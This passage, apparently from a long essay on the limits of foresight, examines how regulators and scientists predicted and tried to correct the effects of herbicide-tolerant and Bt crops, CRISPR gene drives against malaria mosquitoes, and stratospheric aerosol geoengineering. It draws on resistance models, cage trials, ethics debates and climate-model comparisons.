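Seed companies responded by making crops that tolerate additional herbicides. One of these herbicides, dicamba, evaporates easily, and in 2017 it drifted onto more than a million hectares of soybeans that could not tolerate it. Many of the growers who lost part of their crop had not chosen the new seeds.

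### Refuges for susceptible insects

Insects can also evolve resistance, and regulators took evolutionary biologists' advice on this early. Bt crops contain a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which makes proteins that kill certain caterpillars and beetles but are harmless to people. From the launch of Bt cotton in 1996, American regulators required growers to plant some ordinary cotton nearby, and around 2000 they applied a similar rule to Bt maize generally. The ordinary plants are a refuge where susceptible insects survive.

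The strategy depends on how insects inherit resistance. Each insect has two copies of a gene, one from each parent. If resistance is recessive, an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on a Bt crop. If one copy in 1,000 is resistant, about one insect in 500 carries a single resistant copy and dies on the crop, while only one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) carries two and survives.

Without a refuge, these rare survivors can mate only with one another, and all their offspring are resistant. If farmers leave a fifth of their land as a refuge and 100 million caterpillars hatch across the whole area, about 80 survive on the Bt crop and 20 million in the refuge, so nearly every resistant moth mates with a susceptible one. Almost all of their offspring have at most one resistant copy, and the Bt crop kills them.

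The table shows how long this can delay resistance. It assumes that the insects mate at random, the Bt crop kills every susceptible caterpillar, resistance does not reduce the insect's survival or reproduction, and one gene copy in 1,000 confers resistance at the start.

| Inheritance of resistance | Refuge, as share of land | Generations until at least half of all copies are resistant |
|---|---|---|
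| Recessive | None | 1 |
| Recessive | 5% | About 60 |
| Recessive | 20% | About 260 |
| Dominant | 20% | 6 |

For a moth with four generations a year, a 20 percent refuge gives about 65 years of protection if resistance is recessive and a year and a half if it is dominant. Whether resistance is recessive depends partly on how much toxin the plant makes. It is effectively recessive when the plant makes enough to kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene. With too little toxin, those insects survive and even a large refuge fails quickly.

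The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton seeds, allows an unusually good comparison between Arizona and India. Arizona's growers planted refuges, and the insect remained susceptible to Bt cotton for a decade. They then replaced most of the refuges with mass releases of sterile moths, which served the same purpose by mating with any resistant survivors. In 2018 the US government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton. India also required refuges, but most farmers did not plant them, and by the mid-2010s the pink bollworm was eating cotton that contained two different Bt toxins.

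American regulators were less careful about the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae attack maize roots. The Bt maize meant to control it did not produce a high dose of the toxin, and many larvae survived. In 2002 most members of a scientific panel advising the Environmental Protection Agency favoured a refuge of 50 percent. The agency chose 20 percent, and by 2009 researchers were finding resistant beetles in Iowa. The biologists had correctly identified the weakness, and the agency received their advice in time to act on it.

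The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and two colleagues reviewed global data up to 2020 on 73 cases, each covering one pest's response to one toxin in one country. In 26 cases the insects had evolved enough resistance to make the crop less effective in the field, up from 3 in 2005. In another 17 the insects were becoming less susceptible but the crop still worked. The remaining 30 showed no decline in susceptibility. Abundant refuges and recessive resistance were among the conditions that favoured lasting success, as the theory predicts.

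Critics had also warned of resistant insects. *Ethical Evaluation of New Technologies* lists the objection that such insects would multiply and force farmers to use more or stronger pesticides. Resistant insects did evolve, but Bt crops have still reduced insecticide use overall. Unlike Monsanto in its forecast about weeds, the designers of the refuge strategy assumed that resistance would come, and they could say what would speed it up. Most of the worst failures occurred where people did not follow their advice.

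### Harm beyond the farm

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about two decades of experience with GM crops. It found no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, though it called the evolution of resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. It also found that Bt crops tended to support slightly more kinds of insects than ordinary crops sprayed with insecticide. Genes had spread from GM crops to wild relatives, but the committee knew of no case where this had harmed the environment.

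The committee acknowledged that long-term environmental changes are complex and that it often could not reach firm conclusions about them. One example is the decline of the monarch butterfly, whose caterpillars eat only milkweed. Milkweed used to grow among the maize and soybeans of the Midwest until glyphosate killed most of it. Monarch numbers fell over the same period, but the forest where they spend the winter also shrank, and scientists still disagree about how much of the decline the herbicide caused.

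Some effects on the wider landscape surprised people on both sides. In northern China, farmers who planted Bt cotton sprayed less insecticide, and mirid bugs, previously minor pests that the toxin does not affect, spread from the cotton to fruit trees and vines. In the eastern United States, Bt maize killed so many moths that vegetable growers who planted no Bt crops had less damage and needed to spray less. Testing whether a toxin kills a particular insect would not reveal either effect. The Chinese farmers could respond by spraying again, but this cost them part of what they had saved.

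The spread of genetically modified creeping bentgrass has proved much harder to correct. The lawn-care company Scotts worked with Monsanto to make a glyphosate-tolerant variety for golf courses. In 2003 Scotts was growing about 160 hectares of it for seed in central Oregon. Bentgrass is a perennial with tiny seeds and wind-borne pollen, and it crosses with wild relatives. Government scientists found that pollen had carried the new gene to plants up to 21 kilometres away. Windstorms that summer also scattered seed beyond the fields.

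The distance was a surprise because earlier trials had used plots too small to reveal it, but botanists knew enough about how the grass reproduces to expect some of it to escape. The trait also made an obvious remedy ineffective, since glyphosate is a standard way to clear weeds from irrigation ditches, where the escaped grass does well.

Scotts agreed in 2007 to pay a $500,000 penalty, and its contractors spent years searching for the plants and removing them by hand or with other herbicides. This reduced their numbers in places but did not eliminate the grass. In 2010 people found another population in eastern Oregon, which had probably come from seed fields across the border in Idaho. *Genes drive organisms and slippery slopes* (2022) describes the grass as spreading uncontrollably across Oregon. That may be an overstatement, since the known populations grow mostly along waterways in a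 few irrigated districts. In 2017 the US Department of Agriculture stopped regulating the grass. Scotts had promised not to sell it, and local farmers and irrigation districts took over much of the work of controlling it.

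## Gene drives in wild mosquitoes

Gene drives are designed to spread through wild populations, unlike the gene in Scotts' bentgrass, which spread into wild plants against the company's wishes. A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit, so it can become common even if it does its carriers some harm. Researchers hope to use drives against the African mosquitoes that transmit malaria, either by making the insects unable to carry the parasite or by making so many females sterile that the population collapses. Nobody has released a drive into the wild, so the forecasts rest on equations, cage experiments, and releases of insects that carry no drive.

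### How a drive copies itself

A mosquito passes one chromosome from each pair, at random, to each of its offspring, so a gene on only one of the two reaches about half the offspring. Most engineered genes also make an animal slightly worse at surviving or breeding, so natural selection soon removes them from a wild population.

The most developed kind of drive gets round this with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from bacteria. CRISPR uses an enzyme called Cas9 to cut DNA and a short strand of guide RNA to bring the enzyme to one particular matching sequence. Engineers insert the genes for both into a chromosome at the place the guide matches. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the same place on the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the break by copying the matching stretch of the intact chromosome, which contains the drive. Both chromosomes now carry the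 drive, so nearly all the mosquito's offspring inherit it, and the process repeats when they breed.

A modification drive carries a useful gene, such as one for antibodies against the malaria parasite. A suppression drive reduces the population, often by breaking the gene it inserts itself into. One such drive targets *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with one broken copy can still breed, but those with two are sterile and cannot bite. Males are fertile either way and keep passing the drive on.

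### From 1 percent to 98 percent in nine generations

Let p be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry the drive, and let c be the copying rate, which is the probability that a chromosome without the drive gains it from a partner that has it. If mosquitoes mate at random, a share p² of them have two copies and pass the drive to all their young. A share 2p(1 − p) have one copy. They would normally pass it to half their young, but copying raises this to (1 + c)/2. Adding the two groups gives the drive's share in the next generation:

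p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 + c)/2 = p(1 + c(1 − p))

Without copying, c is zero and the drive's share never changes. With c = 0.95, a drive that starts at 1 percent nearly doubles in each of the first three generations, to 1.9, 3.7 and 7.2 percent. It passes 42 percent in the sixth generation and reaches about 98 percent in the ninth.

Published estimates of the spread are slower than the formula's. *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive* (Courtier-Orgogozo, 2025) cites models in which a small release takes over a population in about 10 to 15 generations, or a couple of years for many insects. Other estimates are several dozen generations. The formula overestimates the speed partly because it assumes that carriers leave as many offspring as other mosquitoes do.

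Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give a condition for a drive to spread even when it reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. Suppose a carrier leaves f times as many offspring as a normal mosquito. While the drive is rare, nearly all carriers have only one copy, so its frequency changes by a factor of about f(1 + c) per generation, where c is the copying rate. The drive spreads if this factor exceeds 1. Copying rates in the experiments they reviewed typically ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive can spread while reducing its carriers' offspring by up to 27 percent.

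The formula also treats the chromosome as unchanged when copying fails, but the cell sometimes rejoins the cut ends directly and adds or loses a few letters of DNA. The guide no longer matches the altered sequence, so the drive cannot cut it again. Suppose that half of all cuts end this way, that carriers of the drive have a tenth fewer offspring, and that the drive starts at 3 percent. It then climbs to about 37 percent after 14 generations and declines, because the resistant sequence does not reduce the number of offspring. By that time 56 percent of chromosomes carry a resistant sequence and only 7 percent still have the original, so most of the population is permanently changed even though the drive failed to take over.

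Two further omissions matter for a release. Wild mosquitoes live in scattered populations that occasionally exchange migrants, and they share their habitat with other species that may respond when mosquito numbers fall.

### Cage trials and resistance

Copying works much better in some species than in others. An early drive in mosquitoes copied itself correctly after about 97 percent of cuts, while a similar one in fruit flies did so after only 2 percent at first and never more than 78 percent. But efficient copying does not prevent resistance. In 2017 a team at Imperial College London reported that a mosquito drive against a different fertility gene had spread through caged populations for several generations, then become less common as resistant mutations spread.

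The *doublesex* drive did better because its designers targeted a stretch of the gene that hardly varies, presumably because most changes there stop the gene from working. Courtier-Orgogozo describes how resistant sequences appeared but left females as sterile as the drive itself would have, so they could not rescue the population. The drive eliminated mosquitoes from small cages in 8 to 12 generations, and later did so within a year in larger indoor cages with mosquitoes of mixed ages. According to NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, the researchers reported in December 2025 that a version which also makes most offspring male had eliminated caged populations without generating resistance.

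Designers of a modification drive cannot use this defence, because the drive is meant to leave the mosquitoes healthy. They can instead target several sites at once, so that a chromosome resists only if all of them have changed. But the sites can fail together, as a laboratory's safeguards can. In a 2024 experiment on fruit flies, a drive with four guide RNAs still met resistance because a single large deletion had altered the targeted gene. *Compound effector genes suppress malaria parasite infections in gene-drive population modification strains* describes four newer strains in two African mosquito species. They passed their drives to 95 to 100 percent of offspring, but the effects on survival and breeding were mixed.

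Resistance to a gene drive has far more chances to arise in the wild than in a cage because wild populations are far larger, just as weeds had more chances to evolve resistance in American soybean fields than in Monsanto's laboratory. A cage also has no competing species. Insecticide spraying in the southwest Pacific wiped out two species of malaria mosquito, but a third recovered within a few years by feeding outdoors and earlier in the evening, and replaced them. In Singapore, researchers suppressed one *Aedes* species for two years, and its close competitor did not replace it. A drive that worked perfectly in its target species could lead to either result.

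### Esvelt's change of mind

The biologist Kevin Esvelt and three colleagues at Harvard and in Italy proposed CRISPR drives before anyone had built one. In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014), they suggested using the drives against malaria, invasive animals, and herbicide-resistant weeds. They warned that drives would almost certainly cross national borders, and they asked for public discussion before anyone used one.

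They also proposed that if a drive had unexpected effects, somebody could release a second one, a "reversal drive", to overwrite the changes made by the first. They called this an extremely important safety feature, but conceded in the same passage that it would not necessarily reverse any ecological changes that had happened in the meantime.

Three years later Esvelt withdrew part of the proposal, saying in *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) that including conservation among the uses was a mistake. The paper discusses New Zealand, which plans to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Rats carrying a suppression drive would live there for several years before dying out, and a handful reaching another country might be enough to start the drive there. Somebody might also take them abroad on purpose, since rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion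 a year and people had already smuggled a rabbit virus into New Zealand to protect farm incomes. Esvelt and Gemmell conclude that making a standard drive is probably equivalent to creating a new and highly invasive species.

Noble, Esvelt and colleagues tested this fear with simulations in which chance could eliminate a drive early. When the drive copied itself half the time and reduced its carriers' fitness by 10 percent, releasing ten animals into a population of 500 nearly guaranteed that it would take hold. For malaria mosquitoes the number would be around 70, because they have large families and a few lucky parents produce much of the next generation. In another simulation, the team released 15 animals into one of five linked populations of 100, and one migrant every two generations virtually guaranteed that the drive would spread beyond the first population. Existing resistance gave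 little protection, since more than half of the population had to be resistant beforehand to keep the drive's average peak below 10 percent.

These simulations covered only modification drives. Noble and colleagues say that a suppression drive might eliminate the local population, and itself with it, before any carrier left the area. They still urge caution about suppression drives until someone has modelled how they spread.

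Researchers usually test a new organism by releasing a few, watching them, and releasing more if all goes well. In 2016, the US National Academies recommended field trials of gene drives. But if a few dozen insects can start an invasion, the first trial may become the full release. Esvelt and Gemmell suggest that a field trial probably cannot be safe. They make an exception for malaria because a drive against it is supposed to reach every affected country, few other measures are adequate, and those countries might realistically agree to it.

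Esvelt is hard to accuse of arrogance. He published the dangers before he had anything to release, and his 2017 article has a section on why its own argument might be wrong. Drive researchers have been unusually open about risk, and Courtier-Orgogozo found that they and others now publish more papers on the dangers of these drives than on new technical developments. Yet the episode supports the critics' claim that foresight is poor. Esvelt was one of the people best placed to judge these drives, and he still took three years to conclude that he had recommended them for the wrong purposes. He was fortunate that nobody had acted on the recommendation.

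### Stopping a drive

People can stop spraying an insecticide if they regret it, but a gene drive keeps spreading after the releases end. Stopping it means releasing something else, such as a reversal drive. Courtier-Orgogozo reports that reversal drives look less dependable in models than they did in 2014. Some drives may be unstoppable, depending on when people release them, how the population is spread out and how much each version reduces its carriers' fitness.

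Another approach uses mosquitoes with a gene for a protein that blocks Cas9. Researchers tested this against the *doublesex* drive in large cages, adding males with the blocking gene every three or four days for several weeks. The population survived, but the drive was still present after more than 200 days, and nobody knows whether it would have spread again once the releases stopped. In a real emergency, the people living nearby would have to rely on repeated releases by the team whose first release had gone wrong.

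Even a successful reversal would leave engineered DNA behind. Courtier‐Orgogozo, Morizot and Boëte (2017) point out in *Agricultural pest control with CRISPR‐based gene drive* that all the reversal drives proposed by then leave a remnant of a drive in the genome. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* (2019) similarly points out that a second drive would add more synthetic DNA to the population.

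A reversal drive also needs living mosquitoes to spread through. If a suppression drive has eliminated a population, people would have to bring mosquitoes back from elsewhere, and another species might have taken their place by then. Other species have spread after animals were removed by ordinary means. When people cleared the feral goats and pigs from the Pacific island of Sarigan, an invasive vine that nobody had noticed spread across it.

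Since correction is so difficult, some researchers want drives that stop by themselves. In a "daisy drive", engineers split the drive into a chain of elements. Element C makes B copy itself, and B makes A, which carries the intended change, copy itself. Nothing copies C, so a mosquito with one copy passes it to only half its young, and after five generations of mating with wild mosquitoes about one descendant in 32 still has it. Without C, B stops copying itself and begins to disappear, and eventually A does too. A longer chain spreads the change further before the drive stops.

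A scientific panel of the European Food Safety Authority has suggested testing a self-limiting strain before a self-sustaining gene drive. Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues (2020), in *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, reason that this would reduce uncertainty about the self-sustaining drive, which nobody can currently recall after release. The test would show, for example, whether the engineered mosquitoes can compete for mates outdoors, but not how a drive changes over hundreds of generations, since the test strain is designed not to last that long.

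The P element, a piece of selfish DNA, is a natural parallel to a gene drive. It entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, probably from another fly species, and spread to all its wild populations around the world in the mid-20th century. It is now spreading through a second species, which probably acquired it through a rare cross with *D. melanogaster*. Some designers want their gene drives to cross between the several closely related species of African malaria mosquitoes, but that ability also makes it harder to predict how far a drive would spread.

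### Oxitec's mosquitoes in Jacobina

People often confuse gene drives with the genetically modified mosquitoes that companies and researchers have already released. The British company Oxitec sells male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their young. NDTV's *Did You Know Genetically Altered Mosquitoes Can Help Fight Malaria?* describes Oxitec's recent programme in Djibouti, which releases millions of males to combat an invasive malaria mosquito. In this programme, only the daughters die. The gene cannot copy itself and removes its own carriers, so the company must keep releasing males to maintain the effect.

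The best-known dispute about such a release concerns Jacobina, a city in north-eastern Brazil. For 27 months between 2013 and 2015, Oxitec's partners released about 450,000 male mosquitoes a week there to reduce the population of the species that carries dengue. These males carried an older version of the gene, meant to kill offspring of both sexes. If it killed all the offspring, the releases would shrink the population without altering its genetics.

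In 2019 Benjamin Evans, Jeffrey Powell and colleagues compared the DNA of Jacobina's mosquitoes before, during and shortly after the releases. They reported in *Scientific Reports* that between 10 and 60 percent of the insects, depending on the sample and the criterion, carried some DNA from the released strain, which descended from Cuban and Mexican mosquitoes. They suggested that this mixing had probably made the population more robust. News reports turned this suggestion into a story that the experiment had created hardier mosquitoes.

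Oxitec and other scientists objected strongly. The DNA in question was ordinary mosquito DNA. The study had not shown that the lethal gene persisted, and the researchers had not tested whether the mosquitoes were more robust. Some of the paper's Brazilian co-authors disputed how it presented the results, and in 2020 the journal attached an editorial expression of concern.

The basic finding should not have surprised anyone, because laboratory tests had already shown that about 3 or 4 percent of the offspring survived. If released males father 100 of every 200 young mosquitoes, about 3 of those 100 hybrids survive the gene, so about 3 of the remaining 103 mosquitoes are hybrids. Some of these breed, and the releases added more in every generation for over two years. Anyone who promised that the releases would leave no genetic trace overestimated how well the gene worked, but the claim of a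 tougher mosquito also went beyond the evidence.

The Jacobina releases show that even a self-limiting release can leave foreign DNA in the wild population. They are poor evidence about what a gene drive would do, because that DNA had no special ability to spread and people could stop the releases. A comparable failure in a drive would be harder to end. For instance, if a drive picked up a gene for insecticide resistance, it could carry that gene into places where natural selection would otherwise remove it.

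### Precise genes and unpredictable ecosystems

Courtier-Orgogozo and colleagues describe drives as combining "molecular precision and ecological unpredictability". An engineer can choose the exact sequence that a guide matches and measure how often the enzyme cuts it, but she has no similar way to measure what other species will eat once the mosquito is gone, or which of them will replace it or multiply. Courtier-Orgogozo and colleagues add that drive designers are experts in molecular biology and do not necessarily understand ecosystems well. Critics of recombinant DNA raised a similar concern in the 1970s, but about organisms that were kept indoors.

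The contrast has limits, because a researcher who releases a suppression drive is trying to reduce mosquito numbers, as people already do with insecticides, and ecologists can study places where this has happened. Federica Bernardini of Target Malaria, the non-profit consortium behind the *doublesex* drive, told NewsGhana that environmental studies suggest the target species are not essential to food chains and that others may fill their role without carrying malaria. This finding is useful, but it comes from someone on the project, and in the southwest Pacific the species that took over did carry malaria.

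Ronald Sandler argued in 2004 for a presumption against genetically modified crops. In *The ethics of genetic engineering and gene drives in conservation* (2020), Sandler distinguished two charges. The first is the familiar charge of hubris, that people overestimate their foresight and control. The second concerns attitudes, such as whether people who alter wild genomes come to see themselves as above nature.

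His main argument is about how drives would affect conservation itself. He thinks it is a mistake to assess a powerful technology only as a tool for existing goals, because using it can change the goals. Cars, for example, replaced horses but also changed where and how people lived. Conservationists have mostly tried to protect a species by improving its surroundings. With drives, they could ask how the species itself needs to change to survive among people, and so treat corals or trees as defective when the real problem is what people have done to their habitat. He compares this to a dispute in New York, where researchers began studying the genetics of children's asthma in Harlem and local activists told them to look at the diesel bus depots. He says he does not aim to oppose drives.

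This argument applies most clearly to drives that alter the species people want to save. A malaria drive would alter or remove a threat, which public health workers have been trying to do for a century, so it changes their goals much less. But it also raises the question of whether people should ever wipe out a species on purpose. In 2025 the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues discussed this in *Science*, using as examples the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, invasive rodents, and the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. They concluded that deliberate full extinction might be acceptable, but only in extremely rare cases. Their concern would remain even if every prediction were correct, because someone who values a species for its own sake would still regret its extinction.

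### Malaria deaths and the cost of waiting

Supporters of gene drives answer that refusing to intervene is also a choice, and one whose effects are easy to predict. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, or nearly 1,700 a day, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. The 2026 paper *A target product profile for a rapid diagnostic test* explains that bed nets, spraying and drugs greatly reduced malaria after 2000, but that progress has stalled over the past decade as resistance has grown and money has run short.

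This is a serious argument, and the hubris objection does not directly answer it. Preventing hundreds of thousands of deaths a year would be reason enough to override a presumption against releasing a drive. But the argument also depends on a forecast, because a drive can only save lives if it works. Suppose a successful drive would halve malaria deaths. If success were certain, each year of delay would result in about 305,000 preventable deaths. If the chance of success were one in five, the expected number would be 61,000. That would still be a terrible toll, but an advocate who assumed success was certain would overstate it fivefold. Esvelt and Gemmell add that haste could also lead to deaths, because an unauthorised release would quite likely set back all uses of drives by a decade or more.

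De Graeff, Jongsma and Bredenoord (2021), in *Experts’ moral views on gene drive technologies*, interviewed 33 people who work on gene drives or on related ethics and policy. Supporters and critics listed much the same gaps in knowledge, including how laboratory results would carry over to the wild and what role the target populations play in their ecosystems. Both sides complained that people oversell drives as a "silver bullet". Some supporters feared that a first release might fall short and discredit the field.

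The experts disagreed about how to respond to what they didn't know. A few, mostly social scientists and people from campaigning organisations, thought this ignorance justified a moratorium on releases. Others thought the existing harm justified testing in stages, and some of them said that some uncertainty is unavoidable with any new technology. Testing in stages depends on a small trial staying small, which Noble and colleagues doubt will happen.

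Supporters and critics also compared drives with different alternatives. Supporters usually compared them with insecticides and bed nets, which have side effects of their own. Several critics preferred to improve clinics, water systems and living conditions, and said that drives would treat only a symptom. One supporter said that doing this on the necessary scale would be unaffordable. Nearly all malaria deaths occur in Africa, but only one of the 33 interviewees worked there, in Burkina Faso. The interviews are therefore a better guide to how American and European experts argue than to what the people bearing the risk would accept.

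### Decisions in Africa and at the IUCN

In 2018 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that anyone releasing a gene drive should first obtain the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities. This responds to the part of the hubris objection about risks to other people, but it is difficult to apply to mosquitoes because a village can consent only for itself, and the insects will also reach its neighbours across the border.

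Work in Burkina Faso had been the furthest along. As a first step, Target Malaria released sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive there in 2019. The government suspended the project in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria said it had complied with the country's laws since 2012. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on the research because reducing mosquito numbers could affect the environment unpredictably.

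Two months after the suspension, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and conservation groups, met in Abu Dhabi and narrowly voted down a moratorium on releasing genetically modified wild species. They also adopted a policy on synthetic biology that favours judging each proposal separately. The vote does not bind any government, and it left open how to judge a proposal that cannot first be tested on a small scale.

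Laboratory work in Africa has continued. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (Habtewold, Lwetoijera and colleagues, December 2025) reports that mosquitoes engineered in a Tanzanian laboratory suppressed malaria parasites taken from local patients. These parasites are more varied than the strains laboratories usually keep. The result removes one doubt about modification drives, though it does not test how one would spread outdoors. In Uganda, researchers are studying a strain that produces mostly males but has no drive.

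About 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra in May 2026 to discuss how to regulate gene drive mosquitoes. UA.News reported afterwards that nobody had yet released a gene drive, and that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Ifedayo Adetifa, who used to direct Nigeria's disease control agency, wants each country to assess the evidence for itself and own its data. He has also asked who would be liable for any harm, and whether anyone could stop a release once it had begun.

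## Cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols: what can be predicted and corrected

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would do this by adding sulphate particles to the upper atmosphere. It would be easier to reverse than a gene drive, because the particles do not reproduce. They fall out within a year or two, so anyone using them to cool the Earth would have to keep adding more. Nobody has tried this on a scale that could affect the climate, and the evidence about it comes from volcanoes, computer models and a handful of tiny outdoor experiments.

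### What Pinatubo showed

Aircraft or balloons would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. There the gas turns into sulphuric acid, which combines with water to form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back to space. Rain quickly washes similar droplets out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere they last about a year.

Sulphate droplets scatter sunlight best at a radius of about 0.3 micrometres. Larger ones reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner. When new gas is injected where droplets are already floating, much of it enlarges them, so doubling the injection may not double the cooling. The droplets also absorb heat rising from the Earth and warm the air around them, which can alter winds and rainfall far below. Chemical reactions on their surfaces help chlorine from old refrigerants destroy ozone.

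In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put between 15 and 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The Earth cooled by 0.5 °C for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. In January 1992 James Hansen and three colleagues at NASA published a forecast that the cooling would peak late that year at about half a degree, and they were roughly right.

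But the Pinatubo eruption was a single pulse. Its droplets formed in fairly clean air and were mostly gone within two or three years, before the deep ocean had time to respond. Fifty years of injections would add gas every year to an existing layer of droplets, and the ocean would adjust to the dimmer sunlight. Pinatubo's effect on rainfall is also uncertain. Kevin Trenberth and Aiguo Dai found in 2007 that rain over land had dropped sharply in the year after the eruption. They attributed the drop mainly to the volcano, but an El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that also shifts rainfall, was under way at the time, and the two effects are hard to separate with only one eruption to study.

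### Where the models agree

For the longer run, researchers have to rely on climate models. Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026) compared four of them in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*. In each model, injections began in 2035 at 30° north and south, about 21 km up. They were meant to hold the global temperature at its 2020–2039 average, roughly 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, while greenhouse gas emissions followed an intermediate path. The table gives the results for the last two decades, 2065 to 2084. Each ± is one standard deviation across the four models.

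| Quantity | Average of the four models |
|---|---|
| Cooling | 1.43 ± 0.35 °C |
| Sulphur dioxide injected per year | 12.5 ± 2.8 million tonnes |
| Optical depth of the particle layer | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| Cooling for each million tonnes per year | 0.11 ± 0.01 °C |
| Change in global rainfall due to the injections | −0.11 ± 0.04 mm per day |

Much of the spread in the first two rows exists because the models project different amounts of warming to offset. They give very similar estimates of the cooling from each million tonnes, which is the figure an operator would most want to know.

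This agreement may be partly a coincidence. Optical depth measures how strongly the aerosol layer weakens a direct beam of sunlight. At an optical depth of 0.15, the layer scatters or absorbs about 14 percent of the beam, though most of that light still reaches the ground from other directions. Two of the models produce a high optical depth per tonne but little cooling for a given optical depth, and the other two do the reverse. If one model gives an optical depth of 0.016 per million tonnes and 7 °C of cooling per unit of optical depth, and another gives 0.008 and 14 °C, both predict 0.11 °C of cooling per million tonnes, but at least one must be badly wrong about how the cooling happens.

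Lee and colleagues warn that the agreement "may not imply accuracy" for this reason. The models also represent particles in similar ways, and modellers have checked all of them against Pinatubo, so the models could share an error that only decades of injection would reveal. An engineer who treated the four results as independent confirmations would be overprecise, much like the physicists who understated the errors in their measurements of physical constants.

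### Where they disagree

There are large regional differences behind the global average. In one model, equal injections in both hemispheres made most of the northern hemisphere cooler than intended and left most of the southern hemisphere too warm. In two others, most of the tropics and middle latitudes became up to 1 °C too cool, while some warming remained at one or both poles. The models also distributed the droplets differently. The layer over the poles was about 1.5 times as thick as over the tropics in one model and 3.5 times as thick in another. Sulphur stayed aloft for an average of 8 to 17 months, depending on the model.

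Global rainfall rises by about 0.09 mm a day under warming in these simulations, and the injections reduce it by 0.11 mm a day. The planet ends up slightly drier than at the start, with its temperature back to the starting level. Outside the tropics, the injections mostly cancel the changes that warming brings. Near the equator, they reverse some changes, worsen others and introduce new ones, and the models do not fully agree on the pattern. This disagreement is serious because a small shift in the tropical rain belt can matter more to a farmer than the global average does.

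The effect on ozone is more predictable than one might expect. Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2026), in *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects*, gave the same particle layer to five models that simulate atmospheric chemistry. In all five, global ozone fell over the first three decades, by at most about 10 Dobson units, or roughly 3 percent of a typical total of 300. The models agreed on whether ozone would rise or fall in every part of the stratosphere except the lowest part near the poles. But they differed by up to 4 °C on how much the tropical stratosphere would warm. Because the experiment prescribed the particles, it left out the uncertainty about how they form and grow.

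More models would help distinguish disagreements that reflect the climate from those caused by one program's peculiarities. The main comparison project for solar geoengineering includes only seven Earth system models, while the standard comparison of climate models includes more than 100, according to Reflective's *Expand GeoMIP*. Reflective's *Tracer transport studies* proposes following an inert gas through each model. Since the gas does not clump or grow, any differences in how it spreads would have to come from the modelled winds.

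### Steering by measurement

Supporters of this research have a good technical reply to the objection that the climate is too complex to predict. Operators can choose a target temperature, measure the actual temperature each year and adjust the next year's injections. This corrective control does not require an accurate forecast.

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, tried this in a detailed climate model. They assumed very high greenhouse gas emissions, which would have warmed the simulated planet by about 0.06 °C a year from 2020 to 2099, or nearly 5 °C in all. Their algorithm could inject sulphur dioxide at four latitudes, 15 and 30 degrees north and south, and it had to hold three quantities at their 2020 values:

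- T0, the average surface temperature of the Earth
- T1, the average of temperature times the sine of latitude, which rises when the north warms more than the south
- T2, the average of temperature times (3 sin² latitude − 1)/2, which rises when the poles warm more than the tropics

Each year's injections started from a forecast of the optical depth needed. The algorithm then added a correction. For T0 it was:

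correction = 0.028 × (this year's error in °C + the sum of all yearly errors so far)

The first term responds to this year's error. The second grows as long as the planet stays too warm, so even a small persistent error eventually brings a large response. Similar rules governed T1 and T2, with adjustments for their side effects on one another.

Over 80 years, the typical departure from target was 0.19 °C for T0, 0.06 for T1 and 0.04 for T2. Temperatures stayed this close to target even though the forecast was poor. The team had based it on ten-year test runs, which were too short for the ocean around Antarctica to cool much. Southern injections therefore looked less effective than they were, and the forecast called for far too many of them. The planned increase in global optical depth was about 40 percent too steep. After the first couple of decades, the algorithm cut the southern injections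 well below the forecast.

Kravitz and colleagues had not tested the algorithm in a second model, which they said limited their conclusions. Other teams later used the same approach in a newer version of the model and in the UK's model. The newer version needed about 60 percent of its injections at 15 degrees south, a latitude that the original simulation had hardly used. The UK's model needed most of them at 30 degrees north and south. The algorithm found a workable plan in each model, but a plan copied from one model to another would have been wrong.

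In the simulation, the injections still changed things that the algorithm was not measuring. Because the particles reflect sunlight only when the sun is up, the far north became too cool in summer and remained too warm in winter, though its annual average was about right. Arctic summer sea ice grew beyond its 2020 extent, and global rainfall fell below its 2020 level. In the final year the algorithm injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about three times as much as Pinatubo released. The optical depth reached 0.52, compared with a peak of about 0.2 after that eruption, and there are no observations to check a model against at such levels.

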